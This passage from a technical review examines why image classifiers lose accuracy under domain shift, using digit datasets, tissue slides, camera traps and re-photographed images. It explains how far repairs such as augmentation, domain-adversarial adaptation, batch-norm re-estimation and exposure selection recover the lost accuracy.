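| Known and new camera traps, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Known and new camera traps, trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

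Miller and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a line can appear. Two equally common classes have average images μ and −μ, with random noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(z), where z = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). In the target data, the difference between the classes changes by a factor of α and the noise by a factor of γ, and the class averages also move in a random direction. With many pixels, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so this movement hardly affects accuracy. Every classifier's z is therefore multiplied by about α/γ, which is the slope of the line relating target z to source z.

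You can't tell from a straight line between source and target accuracy whether information is missing. Suppose the classes become half as distinct while the noise stays the same and the class averages don't move randomly. The best classifier for the source is still the best for the target, so matched training can't help, and all of its lost accuracy is due to lost information. If the averages also move randomly, matched training can use the movement as a new cue and recover some accuracy. The source-trained classifiers follow nearly the same line in both cases.

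### Where the line fails

The tissue slides showed no clear linear relationship between in-domain accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Networks with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% there, and averaging each network over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Since some networks reached about 95% without training on the new hospital's slides, those images must contain nearly all the necessary information. A network that scored 50% therefore lost about 45 points to the mismatch between its training slides and the new hospital's.

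Strongly distorting the training images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suggest that similarity among patches from the same slide or hospital may contribute to the spread, because many similar patches provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones.

The line also fits poorly for some digital edits. For CIFAR-10 with ordinary random noise, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can together reverse the relationship, so that target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises.

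### Choosing a model by its source score

*WILDS* shows what a developer might lose by relying on the source score. It compares models whose training settings and stopping points were chosen using held-out source images with models tuned on images from separate new domains, such as the fourth hospital, and tests both on the final target.

| Task and score | Target score, chosen on source images | Target score, chosen on other new domains |
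|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Satellite images, lowest regional accuracy | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| Tissue slides, accuracy | 65.8% | 70.3% |

For camera traps and satellite images, the source score was nearly as good a guide for choosing models. For tissue slides, choosing by source score gave models that scored 98.7% in-domain instead of 93.2% but did 4.5 points worse at the fifth hospital. Accuracy at that hospital varies so much between training runs that the 4.5-point gap could be partly chance.

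A strong correlation also doesn't help much in choosing between models with nearly the same in-domain score. DeepFaune-UK's in-domain macro F1 was between 99.0 and 99.3 whether Fergus trained it on a tenth of the crops or all of them. And the camera-trap results show that pretrained networks can have a different linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain scores than networks trained from scratch, so comparing the two groups by in-domain score can mislead.

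*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial check that needs no target labels, comparing how often pairs of networks agree with each other on the source and on the target. When these agreement rates fall along a line across pairs, source and target accuracy tend to fall along one too. A more direct check is to label some images from places that played no part in training, as *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends before anyone relies on a wildlife classifier. Collecting test images separately doesn't guarantee that they are absent from the training data. Fergus found that 1,039 of 21,640 supposedly new test images were exact copies of images in the training archive, and removed them along with the rest of their sequences.

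### Field losses beside the controlled results

The accuracy losses above range from 4 to 25 points. Plain networks lost far more between MNIST and SVHN (75 points) or when ImageNet photographs shrank from 224 to 64 pixels (48 points). One would expect smaller losses in the field, because a new hospital still uses a slide scanner and a new camera trap still takes similar pictures, whereas the experiments included extreme changes.

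Much of the loss is avoidable in the field data too. Including target images in training recovered about half of the loss on tissue slides and two-thirds on satellite images, compared with two-thirds to 85% of the loss from resolution changes on ImageNet. The field figures are minimums because the training sets contained only some target images.

The order of importance is harder to compare because it depends on the task. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost only 8% of its accuracy on everyday photographs when colour was removed, but differences in dye seem to be the main problem on tissue slides. This fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that medical models rely more on colour. Resolution can explain little of the loss between hospitals, because pixel size in the original scans differs by at most 9%.

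The controlled experiments on lighting, texture, resolution and cameras mostly kept the background fixed or did not account for it. At new camera-trap sites, cropping out most of the background halved the performance loss, so a forecast based only on those four factors could leave out one of the largest causes of degradation.

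## What attempted repairs reveal about the causes

Matched training shows how much of a loss was avoidable, but it needs labelled target images, which developers often lack. Researchers have therefore tried to restore accuracy by altering the source images, adapting the network to unlabelled target images, or changing the photograph itself. If one of these repairs restores accuracy on the same target images, whatever it changed was part of the cause. Many repairs change several things at once, though, so it isn't always clear which change helped.

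### Altering the training digits

Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the source images. Heidari and colleagues compare plain training on MNIST with RandAugment, which applies a few edits picked at random from a fixed list, and with their own method, BiSDG.

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.8% | 52.7% | 39.7% | 76.9% | 49.3% |
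| RandAugment | 54.8% | 74.0% | 59.6% | 77.3% | 66.4% |
| BiSDG | 70.1% | 85.2% | 79.8% | 96.0% | 82.7% |

RandAugment almost doubles accuracy on SVHN without using any street photographs, so at least 27 points of that loss came from MNIST being too uniform. It adds almost nothing on USPS, which is odd because its usual list of edits includes shifts in position, and when French and colleagues shifted MNIST digits by up to two pixels, accuracy on USPS rose by 13 points. RandAugment's edits may have been too strong or too weak for small digits.

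BiSDG simulates five new domains by applying three edits to every MNIST digit.

- *Colour:* changes in hue, saturation and brightness; changes in contrast; and solarisation, which turns the brightest pixels into their negatives.
- *Geometry:* rotation, shifting and slanting.
- *Degradation:* reversed polarity, fewer shades of grey, and an evened-out spread of brightness.
- *Texture:* sharpening, changes in contrast, and blanking out a square.
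- *Scale and shape:* resizing, rotation, and blanking out a square.

Some of these edits closely match known differences between MNIST and the four targets. Reversed polarity occurs in SVHN, SYN and MNIST-M, and shifting and resizing imitate the framing of USPS. But as a whole the edits look like a general list rather than a copy of the targets. None of them adds neighbouring digits, printed typefaces or photographic backgrounds, which someone copying the targets would probably have included. The method also did slightly better than its rivals when trained on photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches (65.3% on average, against 64.1% for the next best).

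The choice of settings is a clearer problem, because Heidari and colleagues based it on accuracy on SYN, one of the four test targets. They varied four settings, including the number of simulated domains and the number of edits in each, and used the values that were most accurate on SYN throughout. Accuracy changed little with the number of domains or edits but more with the other two settings, so the SYN score is probably somewhat too high.

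The experiment also can't show which edit repaired which loss, because the researchers never removed one simulated domain at a time. They did remove a term that penalises the network when tiny, deliberately harmful changes to an image alter its answer. Removing it lowered the average from 82.7% to 79.2%, so most of the gain comes from other parts of the method.

In the paper's algorithm, the main classifier trains only on unaltered MNIST digits. A small extra network trains on the simulated domains. It takes a batch of images and computes a scale and an offset for each of the classifier's features. Much of the improvement may therefore come from rescaling features the classifier already had, as when Mummadi and colleagues adjusted a network to stylised photographs without changing its filters. If the extra network also receives batches of target images during testing, as the paper's formulas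 imply, then BiSDG is partly domain adaptation.

### Making the domains indistinguishable

Adversarial alignment uses unlabelled target images to match a network's features across domains. The best-known version is Ganin and Lempitsky's DANN (domain-adversarial neural network).

1. Shared layers convert every image, from either domain, into features.
2. A label classifier learns to name the digit from the features of source images.
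3. A domain classifier learns to tell source features from target features.
4. During training, the correction signal from the domain classifier changes sign before it reaches the shared layers. Any adjustment that would have made the domains easier to tell apart now makes them harder to tell apart.

If this succeeds, the label classifier should work on target features too, because they resemble the features it trained on.

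ADDA, the method that Tzeng and colleagues proposed, uses separate layers for each domain.

1. Train an encoder (the layers that compute features) and a classifier on labelled source images, then freeze both.
2. Train a second encoder on target images. A domain classifier learns to tell its features from the frozen encoder's source features, while the second encoder learns to prevent this. The two take turns after every batch.
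3. To classify a target image, pass it through the second encoder and then the frozen classifier.

Choi and colleagues applied ADDA to all six pairs of MNIST, USPS and SVHN. The fourth column shows the gain divided by the gap between source-only accuracy and the accuracy of a network trained on the target. The last column shows accuracy on source images passed through the second encoder.

| Source and target | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after | Share of the gap closed | Source accuracy, before and after |
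|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 43.1% | 68.9% | 50% | 98.8%, 98.4% |
| USPS to MNIST | 57.3% | 76.6% | 46% | 95.2%, 94.3% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 57.1% | 69.1% | 29% | 86.9%, 36.6% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 23.7% | 32.9% | 15% | 98.8%, 97.8% |
| SVHN to USPS | 59.7% | 60.6% | 3% | 86.9%, 77.8% |
| USPS to SVHN | 25.7% | 25.4% | None | 95.2%, 94.1% |

The largest gain was from MNIST to USPS, where ADDA reached 68.9%. Other groups get 75% to 82% on this pair without adaptation, so ADDA may mostly have corrected whatever made Choi and colleagues' starting figure so low.

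The same network design scored 86.9% on the SVHN house numbers after training on SVHN, so the failed transfer from USPS to SVHN doesn't mean that the house numbers lack information. Choi and colleagues used 150 training passes for every pair of datasets and suggest that this pair may have needed more.

Adapting an encoder from SVHN to MNIST cut its accuracy on SVHN from 86.9% to 36.6%. The original encoder is unchanged, so a developer who knows which dataset an image comes from can still get 86.9% by using the original for SVHN images. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the shift, but adapting from MNIST to SVHN involves the same shift in reverse and lowered accuracy on MNIST by only a point. The variety of the target images may matter more. An encoder can adapt to MNIST's plain, centred digits without keeping its ability to handle clutter, but to adapt to SVHN's house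 numbers it must still handle many kinds of image.

### Why alignment can put digits in the wrong class

A domain classifier does not use the digit classes. Saito and colleagues point out that target features can therefore match source features overall and still lie near the boundary between two classes, where the label classifier is unreliable.

Their alternative, maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), uses two label classifiers that share feature layers. Both first learn to classify source images. Then, with the feature layers fixed, the classifiers learn to disagree as much as possible on target images while staying accurate on the source. This exposes target images that are unlike any source class. Finally, with the classifiers fixed, the feature layers learn to reduce the disagreement. Disagreement is the average absolute difference between the two classifiers' class probabilities. For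 example, if they give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), the disagreement is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

Self-ensembling, the method of French and colleagues, uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and doesn't try to match the domains directly. The student trains on labelled source images in the usual way, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Each unlabelled target image goes through both copies with different random noise and shifts, and the student learns to produce the same output as the teacher. The network therefore learns from the target images themselves that noise and small shifts don't change which digit is shown.

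The method worked very well when adapting a network from the rendered digits of SYN to the photographed digits of SVHN. The error rate on SVHN was 13.1% with training on SYN alone, 6.9% with the best earlier adaptation method and 2.9% with self-ensembling. A network trained on labelled SVHN images had an error rate of 3.4%. At least for digits, then, unlabelled images were enough to repair the loss caused by real cameras, outdoor light and clutter. This version of the method ignored target images on which the teacher was less than 96.8% confident.

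Adapting from MNIST to SVHN was harder, because the network began to label nearly all the house-number digits as 1. To prevent this, French and colleagues added a penalty for predicting some classes much more often than others. They expect the penalty to do harm when some target classes really are much more common than others. This problem is related to the theoretical result that matching the domains forces errors when their class frequencies differ.

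### Adapting with a hundred target images

Large target collections aren't always available. In their 2026 digit experiments, Kim and colleagues gave each method only 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. Their method trains ten classifiers on random samples of the source data and uses a weighted mixture of their predictions as provisional labels for the target images. It then trains the final classifier to perform well even with the least favourable weights and with small harmful changes to the target features.

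Each cell in the table gives accuracy with 1,000 target images in total and then with 100.

| Method | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| DANN | 66.0%, 61.2% | 82.0%, 74.3% | 74.8%, 51.1% |
| MCD | 79.1%, 61.3% | 89.3%, 84.5% | 96.1%, 85.9% |
| New method | 94.4%, 91.3% | 95.6%, 91.2% | 97.3%, 93.0% |
| New method, settings chosen without target labels | 92.9%, 85.1% | 93.6%, 90.5% | 96.6%, 87.6% |

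With only 100 target images, DANN made a network trained on USPS digits worse at classifying MNIST digits. The new method did well with the same images, so they contained enough information for a useful repair.

The comparison has two advantages that a developer wouldn't have. First, the researchers took equal numbers of images from each class, which requires knowing the classes and removes most of the difference in class frequencies. Second, in every row except the last, they chose settings using ten labelled target images per class. The smaller test used the same number of unlabelled images for adaptation.

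Kim and colleagues also tested a more extreme difference in class frequencies using Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds in front of land or water. They held out the rarest combination of bird and background as the target, so it contained only one of the two classes. One would expect matching the domains to do harm in such a case. DANN lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 35.8%, while the new method raised it to 87.3%.

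### Re-estimating a network's averages

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which keeps each feature in a standard range. During training, it subtracts the feature's average over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The network also stores running averages of the mean and variance, which it uses during testing.

The stored mean and standard deviation may be wrong for a new domain. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on source images, and dim light halves its value everywhere. The target mean is then 5 and the standard deviation is 1. An object that produced 12 in the original light now produces 6.

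- Original light: (12 − 10)/2 = +1
- Dim light, stored values: (6 − 10)/2 = −2
- Dim light, values re-estimated on target images: (6 − 5)/1 = +1

Re-estimating the averages restores the original result without labels or changing the weights. French and colleagues describe a version that trains on the source data and then recomputes the averages on the target data. They report that it set new records when it appeared.

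The repair can also create an error. Suppose a feature is 14 for class A and 6 for class B, and the source has equal numbers of each. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, so the normalised values are +1 for A and −1 for B. If 90% of the target images belong to class A, the mean is 13.2 and the standard deviation is 2.4. The normalised value for class A falls from +1 to +0.33, although its images haven't changed.

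Results on re-photographed images are mixed. Baek and colleagues tested three such methods on a ResNet-18, a small network that scored 80.4% on the original photographs. All the images were taken with automatic exposure.

| Method | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Stored averages | 39.2% | 13.1% |
| Averages from the test batch | 30.7% | 15.8% |
| Blend of stored and new averages | 34.2% | 20.0% |
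| New averages, with scales and offsets adjusted for confident answers | 32.0% | 16.0% |

The best of the three methods recovered 7 of the 67 points lost on prints, and all three made the network worse on screens. Wrong averages therefore explain little of this loss, unless the batches mixed images so different that no single average suited them. Baek and colleagues note that such methods can fail when conditions change quickly.

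BiSDG has a similar step that standardises features using the averages of the current batch. Removing it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on SYN but only 0.3 on SVHN, though Heidari and colleagues call the decline on both particularly noticeable.

### Choosing camera settings for the network

Baek and colleagues' own repair, called Lens, changes the photograph instead of the network. The camera photographs a scene at up to 27 combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO. The network classifies each photograph, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence, meaning the highest probability the network gives to any class. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 networks tested, which was 90.7% on the original photographs.

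| Choice of photograph | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Highest confidence | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Perfect choice among the 27 | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The last row counts an image as correct if any of its 27 photographs is classified correctly. For screens, this figure exceeds accuracy on the original photographs, so some of those successes are probably luck. On prints, Lens barely beats the 58.3% that the networks averaged with a single fixed setting, though the researchers needed labels to find that setting.

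Lens only works if the scene stays still while it takes its photographs, and all 27 take 2.41 seconds. The 18 fastest settings take only 0.16 seconds. With those, the ResNet-18 does about as well on screens (73.7% instead of 73.8%) but much worse on prints (25.1% instead of 34.6%), presumably because short exposures of paper are too dark. High confidence can also be misplaced, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge.

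Im and colleagues instead keep the photographs that produce internal statistics closest to those a CLIP network produces for ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then make altered copies of these photographs, discard uncertain predictions and take a vote among the rest. Their network scored 87.6% on the original photographs.

| Repair | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| None, with automatic exposure | 49.0% | 37.7% |
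| Best adaptation after the photograph is taken | 58.2% | 41.7% |
| Most confident photograph | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| Photographs most like the source, with voting | 87.9% | 67.3% |

A new photograph can help by recording something the old one missed, or by recording the same things in a form closer to the training images. The results in the table can't separate these effects, so the small gains in the second row don't prove that automatic exposure had destroyed information. On screens, DINOv2-g's high score on automatic exposures showed that most of the information was still there, so much of the benefit for weaker networks must come from the more familiar appearance. On prints, DINOv2-g improved from 62.8% to 82.9% when Lens chose the photographs, so missing information is a more plausible part of the cause.

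### Brightening dark photographs

Software can brighten a dark photograph when it can't be retaken. This adds no information about the scene, so any gain in accuracy recovers some of what was lost to mismatch. *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (Liu and Fan, 2025) compiles results from before and after such processing, and the table shows five of its classification results. ExDark and CODaN are image collections that include photographs taken in poor light.

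| Method | Classifier and collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnlightenGAN | ResNet-50, ExDark | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| MPC-Net | ResNet-18, ExDark | 35.8% | 38.6% |
| Lengyel and others | ResNet-18, CODaN | 48.3% | 59.7% |
| DAI-Net | ResNet-18, CODaN | 56.5% | 68.4% |
| Min-Max | ResNet-18, CODaN | 53.3% | 65.9% |

The three large gains come from methods that need no dark training images. At least some of these methods also change how the classifier trains or what features it computes, so brightening alone may not explain the gains. Starting accuracy for the same network and collection ranges from 48% to 56%, so differences of a point or two between methods are meaningless.

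Liu and Fan found that an attractive picture isn't necessarily easier to classify. MPC-Net is among the best methods by two standard measures of image quality, but it added less than 3 points. Processing designed for human viewers can smooth away or distort details that a classifier uses.

### Adding detail to small images

Pathak and colleagues applied five super-resolution programs, which fill in plausible detail, to shrunken photographs before classifying them with EVA-CLIP. All five lowered average accuracy. For images 16 pixels across, accuracy fell from 25.0% to between 8.8% and 20.9%. For images 32 pixels across, it fell from 51.2% to between 26.9% and 48.0%.

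The small images contained enough information for the higher scores, so the invented detail must have misled the classifier. Super-resolution did help slightly in the earlier test by Li and colleagues, which started from 224-pixel images. Those images contain more real detail, so a program has less to invent.

Pathak and colleagues' own repair keeps the network's weights frozen. Before every block of layers, it adds trainable numbers, called tokens, to the numbers that represent each image patch. The researchers trained the tokens on computer-generated pictures so that a shrunken picture would produce nearly the same output as the frozen network gives for the full-size one.

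| Network | 16 pixels, before and after | 32 pixels, before and after | Full size, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 28.1%, 31.3% | 53.5%, 54.1% | 69.6%, 69.0% |
| MetaCLIP | 23.4%, 30.2% | 47.0%, 51.0% | 69.4%, 67.9% |

With the tokens, MetaCLIP almost matches EVA-CLIP at 16 pixels, so most of the difference between the two was avoidable. But the repair recovers only 7 of the 46 points that MetaCLIP lost, and it lowers accuracy at full size by 1.5 points. Lost information doesn't necessarily explain the other 39 points, because the tokens are a modest change to an otherwise unchanged network, and Pathak and colleagues didn't train a matching network on 16-pixel images from the test datasets. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the last layers and recovered only about a third of the loss that full matched training could remove.

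### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. A poor choice can make a repairable loss look permanent. Picking the version with the lowest error on held-out source images can fail badly, as You, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They trained several versions of an adaptation method by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues and chose among them in three ways.

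| Basis for the choice | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 77.6% | 85.9% | 92.0% |
| Weighted source error | 93.2% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Target labels | 93.5% | 93.0% | 97.0% |

From SVHN to MNIST, relying on source error lost 16 points. The second row uses the researchers' own method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which gives more weight to source images that resemble target images. A domain classifier estimates the resemblance from the adapted network's features. With equal numbers of source and target images, each source image gets the weight

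w = (estimated probability of being a target image) / (estimated probability of being a source image)

An image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the domain classifier assigns it an 80% probability of being from the target, and 0.25 if that probability is 20%. Suppose 20% of the held-out source images have a weight of 4 and 80% have a weight of 0.25.

| | Error on target-like images | Error on other images | Plain source error | Weighted source error |
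|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 2% | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| Model B | 10% | 8% | 8.4% | 9.6% |

Model A has the lower plain source error, but model B has the lower weighted error and is the better choice for the target. DEV also corrects for chance variation in the weights, which should average 1.

DEV assumes that images with the same features have the same label in both domains, but alignment can break this assumption. In Zhao and colleagues' example, where matching reversed the classes, source and target features had identical distributions, so every weight would be 1. DEV would therefore estimate an error of 0% for a classifier that got every target image wrong.

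Published gains are therefore hard to compare. One method may look better than an equally good one because its developers chose its settings using target labels, while the other's developers used source error. Kaichao You and colleagues add that labelled target images often help more when used for training than for choosing settings.

### Which losses proved repairable

The table lists one repair for each of six accuracy losses that have a reasonable upper reference. For the digits, the reference is the accuracy of a network trained on the target data. For the photographs, it is accuracy on the undamaged originals, which even a perfect repair might not reach if the damage removed information.

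| Loss | Repair | Accuracy before and after | Reference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN to SVHN | Self-ensembling | 86.9%, 97.1% | 96.6% | All |
| MNIST to USPS | Shifting the training digits | 82.0%, 95.4% | 97.7% | 85% |
| MNIST to SVHN | BiSDG | 27.8%, 70.1% | 96.6% | About 60% |
| Automatic exposure of screens | Photographs most like the source, with voting | 49.0%, 87.9% | 87.6% | All |
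| Automatic exposure of prints | Photographs most like the source, with voting | 37.7%, 67.3% | 87.6% | 59% |
| Photographs shrunk to 16 pixels, MetaCLIP | Added tokens | 23.4%, 30.2% | 69.4% | 15% |

The repair for the shift from MNIST to USPS gives the clearest diagnosis. It changed only the position of the training digits, so it shows that framing caused most of the accuracy loss. The repairs for SVHN show that nearly all of the loss is avoidable when the classifier is trained on SYN, and most of it when the classifier is trained on MNIST. But they combine too many changes to separate the effects of polarity, contrast, colour and clutter.

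The repairs left about two-fifths of the loss on prints and most of the loss on very small photographs. Missing information is also most plausible in these cases, since paper reflects little light in a short exposure and a 16-by-16-pixel image has only 256 pixels. But none of the repairs proves that information is missing. Training a large network on many such images is a better test of what they still contain.
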